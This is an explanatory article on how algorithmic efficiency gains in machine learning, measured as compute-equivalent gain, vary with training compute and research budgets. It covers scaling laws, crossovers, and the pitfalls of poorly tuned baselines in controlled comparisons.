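# How algorithmic efficiency gains in machine learning depend on the compute budget available to researchers

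## Training compute, scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

In machine learning, algorithmic efficiency measures how much computation a training method needs to bring a model to a given level of performance. If a new method matches an older one with half the computation, the efficiency gain is twofold. "Algorithm" here covers the design of the neural network, the rule that updates its weights, the choice of data, and how a developer divides computation between a bigger model and more data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists algorithmic advances, compute (computing resources) and data as the three inputs that drive the most capable AI systems.

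Some efficiency gains are the same at every size of training run. Others are slight, or even negative, in small runs and very large in big ones, although researchers commonly quote a gain as one number. The compute available to researchers therefore affects both how much compute an idea saves and what they can learn about the idea before they use it in a large run.

### Training compute and loss

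Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For Transformers, the neural network design behind most current language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training a model with 1 billion parameters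 on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, after growth of about fivefold a year.

The formula is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. Other researchers count the embeddings, so Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, had to convert between the two conventions before comparing the Kaplan and Chinchilla results. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, N includes only those active weights.

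The usual measure of performance is validation loss, which is calculated on text held back from training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A loss of 3 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to about 14%.

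Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. Its general form is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. E is the irreducible loss. It reflects the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove however large it is. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models on web text and used an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats. Other fits that they cite run from 1.68 to 2.01, depending on the dataset and the method. For a modern Transformer they found an exponent of 0.093. That is a shallow slope. Ten times the compute removes only about 19% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes roughly 1,700 times the compute.

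Subtracting E from the loss and plotting the remainder against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α. This pattern comes from observed data and may not continue beyond it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. The law also assumes that the developer uses compute well. A model that is too large or too small for its training data has a higher loss than the law predicts for the same C.

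### From equal performance to a ratio of compute

The shallow slope makes improvements in loss hard to interpret. With the exponent of 0.093, a drop of 0.05 nats is worth about 1.3 times the compute when the loss is 2 nats above the floor, and about 1.7 times when it is 1 nat above. Gains in test accuracy are similarly hard to interpret, and scores on different tests have no common unit. One solution is to compare the compute needed to reach the same performance.

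Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute it took to train image recognition networks to a fixed level of accuracy. They retrained later designs until each matched the 79.1% score on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, achieved by AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. It halved every 17 months when they used the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, as the target.

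These numbers depend heavily on small choices, such as when training stops and the level of performance at which models are compared. AlexNet was very close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. VGG-11, a successor that ended up more accurate than AlexNet, used about 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so it was a step backwards when judged at that level alone.

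Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) gave the measure its present name in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. Each technique had its own benchmarks, so they converted every improvement into an equivalent increase in training compute. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without the technique would need an estimated compute C′ to match that score, the ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. For example, Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute. Its CEG on those benchmarks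 was therefore above 20.

The same ratio applies to training algorithms. The CEG of a new algorithm is the compute that an older reference algorithm needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute that the new one needs. If the reference algorithm takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.6 and the new one takes 2 × 10^20, the CEG is 3. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) compares optimizers, the rules that update a model's weights. To reach a loss of 2.635, Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than the widely used AdamW, and a modified Muon needed 2.01 times less than AdamW.

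A CEG is specific to a measure of performance. Davidson and colleagues warn that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra training tends to help with many tasks, while a technique may help with only one. Both algorithms should also be run with sensible settings and a sensible balance of parameters and data, because otherwise the ratio partly reflects how poorly the reference was run.

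### The gain as a function of compute

Davidson and colleagues calculated each compute-equivalent gain at the scale the technique's inventors had used. They noticed that step-by-step prompting helped larger models more but did not try to quantify the effect, and they said it was unclear how these gains change with training compute.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs. When they trained small language models at two sizes, the compute-independent changes together gave a CEG of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. These results fit the classification, but experiments on two sizes of small model cannot show what happens at scales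 a million times larger. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) ran longer series of experiments and concluded that a few strongly scale-dependent innovations account for most of the historical gains they could trace.

Gundlach and colleagues also defined CEG as a function f of compute, such that training with a new algorithm on compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training with a reference algorithm on compute C. If f(10^22) = 10, the new algorithm needs 10^21 FLOP to match a reference run of 10^22 FLOP. The usual single-number CEG is the value of this function at one point. C is the compute of the reference run, and when the gain changes quickly with compute, it matters whether a reported gain of "tenfold at 10^22 FLOP" refers to that run or the smaller one. If the reference algorithm stops improving at a certain loss, the ratio is undefined for any better loss, because no amount of compute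 would let the reference algorithm reach it.

A gain is scale-independent if its CEG function is constant and scale-dependent if the function varies with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates how large the difference can be with a hypothetical algorithm that has a CEG of 2 at 10^15 FLOP. If the gain is scale-independent, the CEG is still 2 at 10^25 FLOP, and one test at any scale would have been enough to establish it. If the gain is scale-dependent, the CEG at 10^25 FLOP might be 1,000, and only tests at several scales could reveal the trend.

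On the logarithmic plot, the CEG is the horizontal distance between the two algorithms' lines. This distance is constant if the lines are parallel and varies if their slopes differ, in which case the lines draw apart or cross. Recent papers often report such distances as "compute multipliers". For example, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes changes to the Transformer whose multipliers rise with scale, the largest reaching 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP.

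### Effective compute

Many forecasts of AI progress combine hardware and algorithms into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an algorithm's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) over a fixed reference algorithm. A run of 10^24 FLOP with an algorithm whose CEG is 3 counts as 3 × 10^24 effective FLOP, because the reference algorithm would need that much compute to perform as well. Anson Ho (2026) of Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, describes a better algorithm as shifting the curve of capability against compute sideways, and notes that this assumes the curves are parallel.

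Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, and efficiency had improved 25-fold over the same years, so they multiplied the two to get a 7.5 million-fold increase. However, they had measured the 25-fold gain on networks that only had to match a 2012 image classifier, and they applied it to runs up to 300,000 times larger. They labelled the estimate speculative and thought 25 was probably too low, partly because machine translation had seen a 61-fold gain in three years. They may well have been right, but the product is exact only if the efficiency gain is the same at both scales, which nobody had checked.

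More elaborate models also make this assumption. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI automation, describes the state of algorithms at any date as the number of effective FLOP per actual FLOP. The paper acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses how it varies with the scale of computation.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of how capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T. In the usual model, capability equals A × T. In a deliberately extreme alternative, it equals min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to exploit them. If T is 10 and A rises from 10 to 1,000, capability rises from 100 to 10,000 in the usual model but stays at 100 in the alternative until T increases. Real algorithms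 presumably lie somewhere between these cases, and where they lie determines whether an efficiency gain helps a developer whose compute has stopped growing.

### Two meanings of "compute budget"

So far compute has meant the size of one training run. A laboratory's compute budget is usually much larger because it also covers trial runs, failed ideas, synthetic training data and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of this spending went to the final training runs of released models at three AI companies. The share was 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese companies. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the experiments' share of the computation was probably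 somewhat lower than their share of the spending.

The compute used in a single run determines how large a gain a given algorithm provides, because the CEG function is evaluated at that level of compute. The research compute budget, which is all the compute a team can use for experiments, governs how the team finds such algorithms. The standard measures exclude the compute used in that search. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run of each network. EfficientNet, the network behind their 44-fold figure, owed much of its advantage to an automated search through possible designs, and the figure does not include the compute used for that search.

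Researchers must also choose how large to make their experiments. With 10^24 FLOP, a team can run 10,000 experiments of 10^20 FLOP each or 100 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each. The experiment scale is the training compute of one such experiment, and the target scale is the training compute of the large run in which the team will use the winning idea. If a gain is scale-independent, the team can measure it as well in small experiments as in large ones, apart from measurement noise. If gains are scale-dependent, the ranking of ideas in small experiments may not hold at the target scale.

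## How an algorithm's gain can change with training compute

Whether a gain grows, shrinks or holds steady depends on how the new algorithm's scaling law differs from the old one's. Suppose the old algorithm's loss above the irreducible level E is A·C^(−a), and the new algorithm's is B·C^(−b). On the logarithmic plot, A and B set the heights of the lines, and a and b set their slopes.

### Parallel lines

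If the exponents are equal, the lines are parallel and the CEG is (A/B)^(1/a) at every level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer. With that exponent, a coefficient 5% lower gives a CEG of 1.7.

The saving in compute is constant here, but the improvement in loss shrinks as compute grows, because both excess losses fall and the gap between them narrows in proportion. A narrowing gap in loss is therefore weak evidence that the compute saving is shrinking.

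A parallel shift can also make training less efficient. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict the energies and forces in molecules. In one experiment, they added a penalty meant to teach an ordinary network that rotating a molecule rotates its forces. The penalty required five rotated copies of every example, so each example took six times as much compute. The slope of loss against compute stayed the same, but the whole curve shifted towards more compute, so the CEG was below 1 at every scale.

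Researchers have to decide how large a difference between scaling exponents they can ignore. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 to their modern Transformer and 0.089 to a version with four components reverted to older forms. They treated the gain between the two as constant, which is reasonable over the range they tested. But if the exponents are taken at face value, the gain would nearly double over a millionfold increase in compute.

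### A steeper exponent

When the slopes differ, the gain itself becomes a power of compute. The two algorithms perform equally well when

A·C_old^(−a) = B·C_new^(−b)

where C_old is the old algorithm's compute and C_new is the new one's. The CEG is C_old/C_new. Solving for C_new and substituting gives the gain in terms of the old algorithm's compute:

CEG = (A/B)^(1/b) · C_old^(1−a/b)

Solving for C_old instead gives the same gain in terms of the new algorithm's compute:

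CEG = (A/B)^(1/a) · C_new^(b/a−1)

Gundlach and colleagues fitted excess loss as a function of training compute, C. The fit was 39.7·C^(−0.067) for an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer, and 86.2·C^(−0.093) for a modern Transformer. The gain therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, or as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, an LSTM would have an excess loss of 1.31 nats. A Transformer would reach that loss with 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so the CEG is about 365. But a Transformer trained with the full 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have an excess loss of 0.76 nats, and an LSTM would need 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, which gives a CEG of about 3,600.

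A developer about to train an LSTM with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP could reach the same loss with 1/365 of the compute by switching to a Transformer. A developer who had used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP on a Transformer would have needed 3,600 times as much compute to match its loss with an LSTM. Both numbers are correct, but they differ because the comparisons are at different levels of loss, and the gain is larger at the lower loss. The numbers would be equal if the two scaling lines were parallel, but when the slopes differ, anyone quoting a gain has to say which algorithm's compute it refers to.

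Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) function by the reference algorithm's compute, but their headline estimates seem to use the newer algorithm's. They estimate that moving from LSTMs to well-proportioned Transformers of the older design gave a 1,309× gain in 2023. Their fit for that design, 74.9·C^(−0.089), gives about 1,400× if C is the Transformer's compute but only about 230× if C is the LSTM's.

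All of these numbers extrapolate over at least four orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents can greatly change the results. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25%, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. Their estimate of the total gain from all innovations, 3,360× in the main analysis, then ranged from 485× to 35,860×, so the direction of the trend is much more certain than its size.

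### Crossovers

Two power laws with different exponents always cross somewhere. If both algorithms have the same irreducible loss, the CEG equals 1 at

C* = (B/A)^(1/(b−a))

and the algorithm with the steeper slope is worse at any smaller scale. For the LSTM and the Transformer, C* is about 9 × 10^12 FLOP. The fits begin at 10^16 FLOP, so this crossing has no practical meaning. An algorithm with a C* of 10^20 FLOP would be another matter, because it would look like a failure in every cheap experiment.

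Two of the molecular networks that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared cross over at a more ordinary scale. GemNet-OC works with distances and angles between atoms, while eSEN carries more detailed directional information through its layers. eSEN's fitted curve is steeper, with an exponent of 0.403 against 0.255, but its coefficient is also higher, and the two curves cross at about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. eSEN's CEG over GemNet-OC is about 0.4 when GemNet-OC uses 10^15 FLOP and about 2.2 when it uses 10^17 FLOP. A team that tested both networks only at the smaller scale would therefore choose GemNet-OC, even though eSEN is more efficient at the larger one.

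*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) reports direct measurements of a reversal in very small language models that were trained on piano music before text. Using a larger set of music instead of a smaller one made results 3.1% worse in the smallest model but 6.1% better in the largest, which had about 400,000 parameters. This is weak evidence about models of useful size.

An algorithm can also help when training compute is small and hurt when it is large. Forethought cites a finding that filtering training data has this effect.

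### Correcting the split between parameters and data

A mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and data can waste more compute as developers scale up. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 putting most additional compute into model size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model named Chinchilla, concluded that parameters and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the earlier error to small models, uncounted embedding parameters and a warm-up phase of fixed length at the start of training.

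To calculate what the correction is worth, they take the fitted law of Hoffmann and colleagues as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a given C, Kaplan's rule sets N at 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73 and D at 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27. Putting these into the law gives the loss of a run that follows Kaplan's rule. The next step is to find how much compute the best possible split would need for the same loss. Dividing C by that amount gives the CEG:

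CEG = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

Here C is the compute of the run that follows Kaplan's rule. Inside the brackets, 28,738/C^0.2482 is the excess loss due to limited model size and 20.34/C^0.0756 is the excess due to limited data.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan split: parameters / tokens | Chinchilla split: parameters / tokens | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.27 billion / 6.2 billion | 0.23 billion / 7.3 billion | 1.0 |
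| 10^21 | 7.7 billion / 22 billion | 1.8 billion / 91 billion | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion / 43 billion | 5.8 billion / 373 billion | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 222 billion / 75 billion | 15 billion / 1.1 trillion | 7.3 |

At 10^19 FLOP the two rules nearly agree, so the correction yields no gain. The gain is larger at both smaller and larger budgets, and is about 1.5 at 10^17 FLOP. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule produces a model with fewer training tokens than parameters, and the shortage of data accounts for 0.43 of the model's 0.53 nats of excess loss.

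This curve approaches a power law only at extremely large scales, where the data term alone matters and the gain grows as C^0.508. Gundlach and colleagues offer a shortcut based on that limit, but at 10^23 FLOP the model-size term still matters, so the shortcut gives a gain of only 3.0, less than half the value from the full formula.

The calculation shows how much the correction would save a developer who had followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many of the historical models followed.

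### Removing a limit

Some techniques do little until the older method stops working. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained an ordinary network for 100 passes over just 1% of their molecules. Its loss followed the usual power law until the network began to overfit. When they also randomly transformed the molecules during training (data augmentation), the loss followed the same power law as it had with fresh data. Augmentation therefore adds little in the early passes. Later, the CEG is undefined at losses that the network can't reach without augmentation.

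Instability creates a similar limit. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) reports that the performance of BERT and Electra, two older designs for models that analyse text, collapsed on later tasks when the models were scaled to 1 billion parameters. Careful tuning then rescued Electra. A stable alternative would have looked far more valuable before that tuning than after it, so gains of this kind depend on how much work has gone into fixing the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues had the same problem with a simple optimizer, SGD, and found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with it using batches of more than 128 examples.

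FLOP counts barely reflect memory limits. Splitting a model across many chips does not reduce the arithmetic needed to train it, so the technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is at most 1 while the model fits on one chip. Once the model is too large for one chip, a developer without the technique may not be able to train it at all.

A gain may also fade with scale because of the rest of the model's design more than the algorithmic change itself. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) tested smaller starting values for a model's weights. This lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The improvement in loss would shrink with scale even if the change saved a constant fraction of compute, but hardly by a factor of 17. The paper traces the decline to a small constant inside the normalization layers,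 which swamped the effect of the smaller weights, and to the model's attention becoming concentrated on the first token. Removing both obstacles restored the benefit.

### What sets the exponent

Theorists disagree about whether a better algorithm can change the exponent or only the coefficient. Much of their work concerns how loss depends on data or model size alone, but these results carry over to compute. If one part of the excess loss falls with model size N as N^(−α) and another falls with dataset size D as D^(−β), then the total excess loss falls with compute C as C^(−αβ/(α+β)) when compute is split optimally between model size and data.

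The most common explanation is that the exponent comes from the data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from two measurable properties of text. Correlations between tokens weaken with the distance n between them as n^(−β), where β is a property of the text, not the data exponent above. Uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). With more training data D, a model can detect weaker correlations and so use more distant tokens. The usable distance grows as D^(1/(2β)), so the excess loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

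The formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives exponents of 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both are consistent with the learning curves of two types of small Transformer. However, the tests cover dependencies over a few tens of tokens, and current models process far longer texts.

Under this theory, architecture can still affect the exponent. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the tokens within its usable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and older kernel methods to fail at this and have much worse exponents, while many deep networks may share one exponent and differ only in their coefficients. Changing the algorithm would then bring a gain that grows with compute if the old one was too weak to exploit the structure of the text, and a constant gain otherwise. The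 LSTM's lower exponent would fit this account, but this explanation is a conjecture.

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic features of language models fix the scaling exponents, whatever the details of the data or architecture. One such feature is the softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, the softmax makes the training signal fade as training proceeds, and loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. Combined with their results for width and depth, this makes excess loss proportional to C^(−1/6), where C is training compute. If they are right, changing the architecture, data or optimizer would change only the coefficient, so the gain from one current design over another would be the same at every compute budget.

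Their formula matches published losses from several model families, including Chinchilla, but not the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on much smaller models. Liu and Gore suggest that the statistics of the data may govern an early stage of training and the softmax a later one. If so, exponents from small experiments may not apply to large runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives some support to both views. Transformers followed scaling laws even when trained on random walks through graphs, which had no power-law correlations, but the data exponent fell as the training data became more like natural language.

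The clearest evidence that architecture can change how the gain scales comes from models of molecules. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found compute exponents of 0.142 for an ordinary network, 0.173 and 0.255 for two designs that respect rotational symmetry, and 0.403 for eSEN. eSEN's exponent also rose when the model represented directions in more detail. eSEN's gain over the ordinary network grows as C^0.65, where C is the ordinary network's compute, so it more than quadruples with every tenfold increase in C. Gains that grow this fast may be rare in language models, because text has no obvious equivalent to the exact symmetries of molecules, which a designer can build into a network.

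Optimizers might change the exponent too. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model that memorizes facts, some common and some rare. Plain gradient descent learns the rare facts slowly because they contribute little to each update, whereas Muon learns common and rare facts at similar rates. If a fact's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^β, the excess loss falls as 1/T² over T steps with Muon and no faster than 1/T^(1−1/β) with gradient descent. For β = 2, cutting the excess loss 100-fold takes about 10 times as many steps with Muon and at least 10,000 times as many with gradient descent. But developers do not train language models with plain gradient descent, and switching from AdamW to Muon would gain less than this comparison suggests.

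Ramani and Jain (2026) simulated a wider range of optimizers in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*. Their random-feature model passes each input through N fixed random units and trains only the weights that combine the units' outputs. The variance of the inputs in direction i falls as i^(−(1+s)), and gradient descent learns more slowly in directions with less variance. A preconditioner rescales the updates to make the learning speeds more even, and the full natural gradient makes them equal.

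At s = 1, which Ramani and Jain consider typical of language, the loss fell with model size N as N^(−0.118) under gradient descent and N^(−0.314) under the full natural gradient. Doubling the model's size cut the loss by 8% with gradient descent and 20% with the natural gradient. The loss fell as N^(−0.163) with their stand-in for AdamW and N^(−0.308) with their stand-in for Muon. At s = 0.25, the differences were much smaller.

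These exponents describe model size, not compute, so they do not translate directly into a CEG function. They also partly reflect unfinished training. Gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, and its loss for the largest model at s = 1 was still 86% above the best achievable. Ramani and Jain computed the full natural gradient's solution directly, so unfinished training did not affect it. The simulated networks also cannot learn new features, and in real networks feature learning might provide some of the preconditioner's benefit. Ramani and Jain also point to measurements in which Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as language models grew.

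*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) gives a possible reason to doubt that the difference in exponents would remain after good tuning. In its model of a single softmax layer, optimizers differ in how loss falls during training and in how their best settings change with scale. With the best settings for each, though, loss falls as the inverse cube root of the amount of data for all of them.

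## Measuring a gain with controlled training runs

Researchers can't tell from theory alone which changes alter a scaling exponent, so they have to train models and measure. In a controlled comparison, they train the reference algorithm and the new one under the same conditions at several levels of compute, then calculate how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. Most of the difficulty is in making the comparison fair to both algorithms.

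### The procedure

Researchers first fix the training data, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the measure of performance. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on C4, a collection of web text, with GPT-2's tokenizer, and set aside 500,000 tokens to measure loss.

The next step is to tune each algorithm's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. They include the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights; the batch size, which is the amount of data used for each update; and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. Both algorithms should get the same tuning effort, though they will rarely end up with the same settings. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, separately for each architecture. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each width to find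 the best rate, then fitted a power law to those rates to choose one for every model size.

They then trained models of many sizes, with the Transformers ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Each run traces a falling curve on a plot of loss against compute. The lower edge of these curves is the compute-optimal frontier, the lowest loss any model reached with a given amount of compute. Points above it come from models that were too large or too small for the compute spent, and researchers discard them. Every run continued to 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual Chinchilla ratio, because stopping earlier could have cut off part of the frontier.

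Each algorithm needs its own frontier because the best ratio of data to parameters can differ between algorithms. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the best ratio was 9.6 tokens per parameter with the optimizer Adam and 7.4 with Muon.

The last steps are to fit a scaling law to each frontier, solve both for the compute that gives a chosen loss, and divide. Some researchers fit a curve only for the reference algorithm. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers with AdamW. For each model size they fitted AdamW's loss as

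L = c + k·D^(−b)

where D is the number of training tokens and c, k and b are constants. If a new optimizer reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW's curve reaches it at 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3. At a fixed model size every token costs about the same compute, so this is also the ratio of compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) does without a fitted formula and draws straight lines between the reference algorithm's losses at neighbouring budgets.

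If the new algorithm is better, the reference algorithm would need more compute to match the new algorithm's largest run than any reference run used, unless the researchers trained the reference algorithm for longer. Without those longer runs, they have to extend the reference curve beyond the measured results to estimate the gain. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) marks each value that depends on such an extension.

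A measured gain also needs an error range, which a bootstrap can provide. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a study of language models that reuse their layers, groups its runs by compute budget and architecture, draws 200 random samples of the groups with replacement, and refits the scaling law to each sample. For one parameter of the law, the main estimate was 0.46, and the middle 95% of the refitted values ran from 0.41 to 0.53. Separate fits to the lower-compute and higher-compute runs gave 0.44 and 0.49, so there was little sign that the parameter changes with scale.

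A bootstrap cannot detect a mistake that affects all the runs. Gundlach and colleagues report margins of at most 0.001 on their scaling exponents, but they expect most of the real uncertainty to come from tuning, the dataset and the assumed irreducible loss.

### Why small errors in loss matter

If loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute, small changes in the two follow the formula

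dC/C = −(1/α)·dL/L

Estimates of α for language models go as low as 0.05. At that value, as Qiu and colleagues point out, a 2% error in loss becomes a 40% error in compute. This is because dividing by 0.05 is the same as multiplying by 20. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and the exact figure here is nearer 50%. If poor tuning leaves the reference algorithm's loss 2% too high, a new algorithm with no real advantage will appear to have a CEG of about 1.5.

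This version of the formula ignores the irreducible loss E. Including it gives

dC/C = −(1/α)·dL/(L − E)

and the same error then matters more as models approach the floor.

### Poorly tuned baselines

Wen and colleagues examined a set of AdamW hyperparameters that many optimizer papers had taken from GPT-3. In a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made training up to twice as efficient. Several of those papers had claimed that a new optimizer was twice as efficient as AdamW. After Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer, the largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times.

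They tuned one hyperparameter at a time, holding the others fixed. They tried every value on a grid, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. In one example with AdamW, doubling the warm-up period (during which the learning rate rises from zero) and halving the batch size lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. On the Transformer curve of Gundlach and colleagues, that improvement would be equivalent to using about 1.3 times the compute, which is at least as large as many genuine gains from new optimizers. This is only a rough estimate because the curve comes from a different model.

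A comparison can also be unfair when both algorithms use identical settings, because the best settings differ between algorithms. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. In a model with 520 million parameters, doubling the learning rate from its best value eroded the optimizer Soap's lead over another optimizer, Mars. The order of the data can matter too. Earlier work on the optimizer Sophia had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With fully shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia in models with under half a billion parameters.

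Small models need the most careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried only four random hyperparameter combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations they could see one, but it predicted the performance of larger models poorly. Its predictions became accurate only with 256 combinations.

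This is because good settings are rarer in small models. About 7.9% of combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries for the same 73% chance.

This difference in sensitivity can distort the shape of the CEG function as well as its level. The new algorithm's gain will seem to shrink with scale if researchers tune the reference algorithm worst in their smallest models, and to grow if they tune it worst in their largest. Gundlach and colleagues trained models about as small as those Lourie and colleagues used to fit their laws, and tuned only the learning rate in their scaling experiments. Their exponent for the Transformer agrees with an independent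 estimate, which is reassuring, but there is little published work on scaling LSTMs to check their LSTM exponent against. They acknowledge that a wider search might improve the LSTM's scaling.

### Comparing models before training has finished

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. This lets the weights settle and brings a late drop in loss, the size of which depends on the optimizer. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross, sometimes more than once, while the learning rate was falling, so the optimizer that led partway through a run was not always the best at the end. They recommend comparing only finished runs. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, when they tested an optimizer wrapper that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. The wrapper did slightly worse than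 ordinary weight decay at first, then overtook it as the learning rate fell.

Building a frontier from whole training curves, as Gundlach and colleagues did, is a problem because some of the points are taken before the learning rate has finished falling. This affects both algorithms, though not necessarily to the same degree. Training a separate model to completion for every point would avoid the problem but require much more compute.

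### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Trying 256 combinations of hyperparameters on a large model would take too much compute. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a single training run with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens took about 40,000 GPU-hours on H200 data-centre chips. The paper tested only one or two additional learning rates on its largest models. Researchers therefore tune a small model and use a rule to adjust its settings for larger ones.

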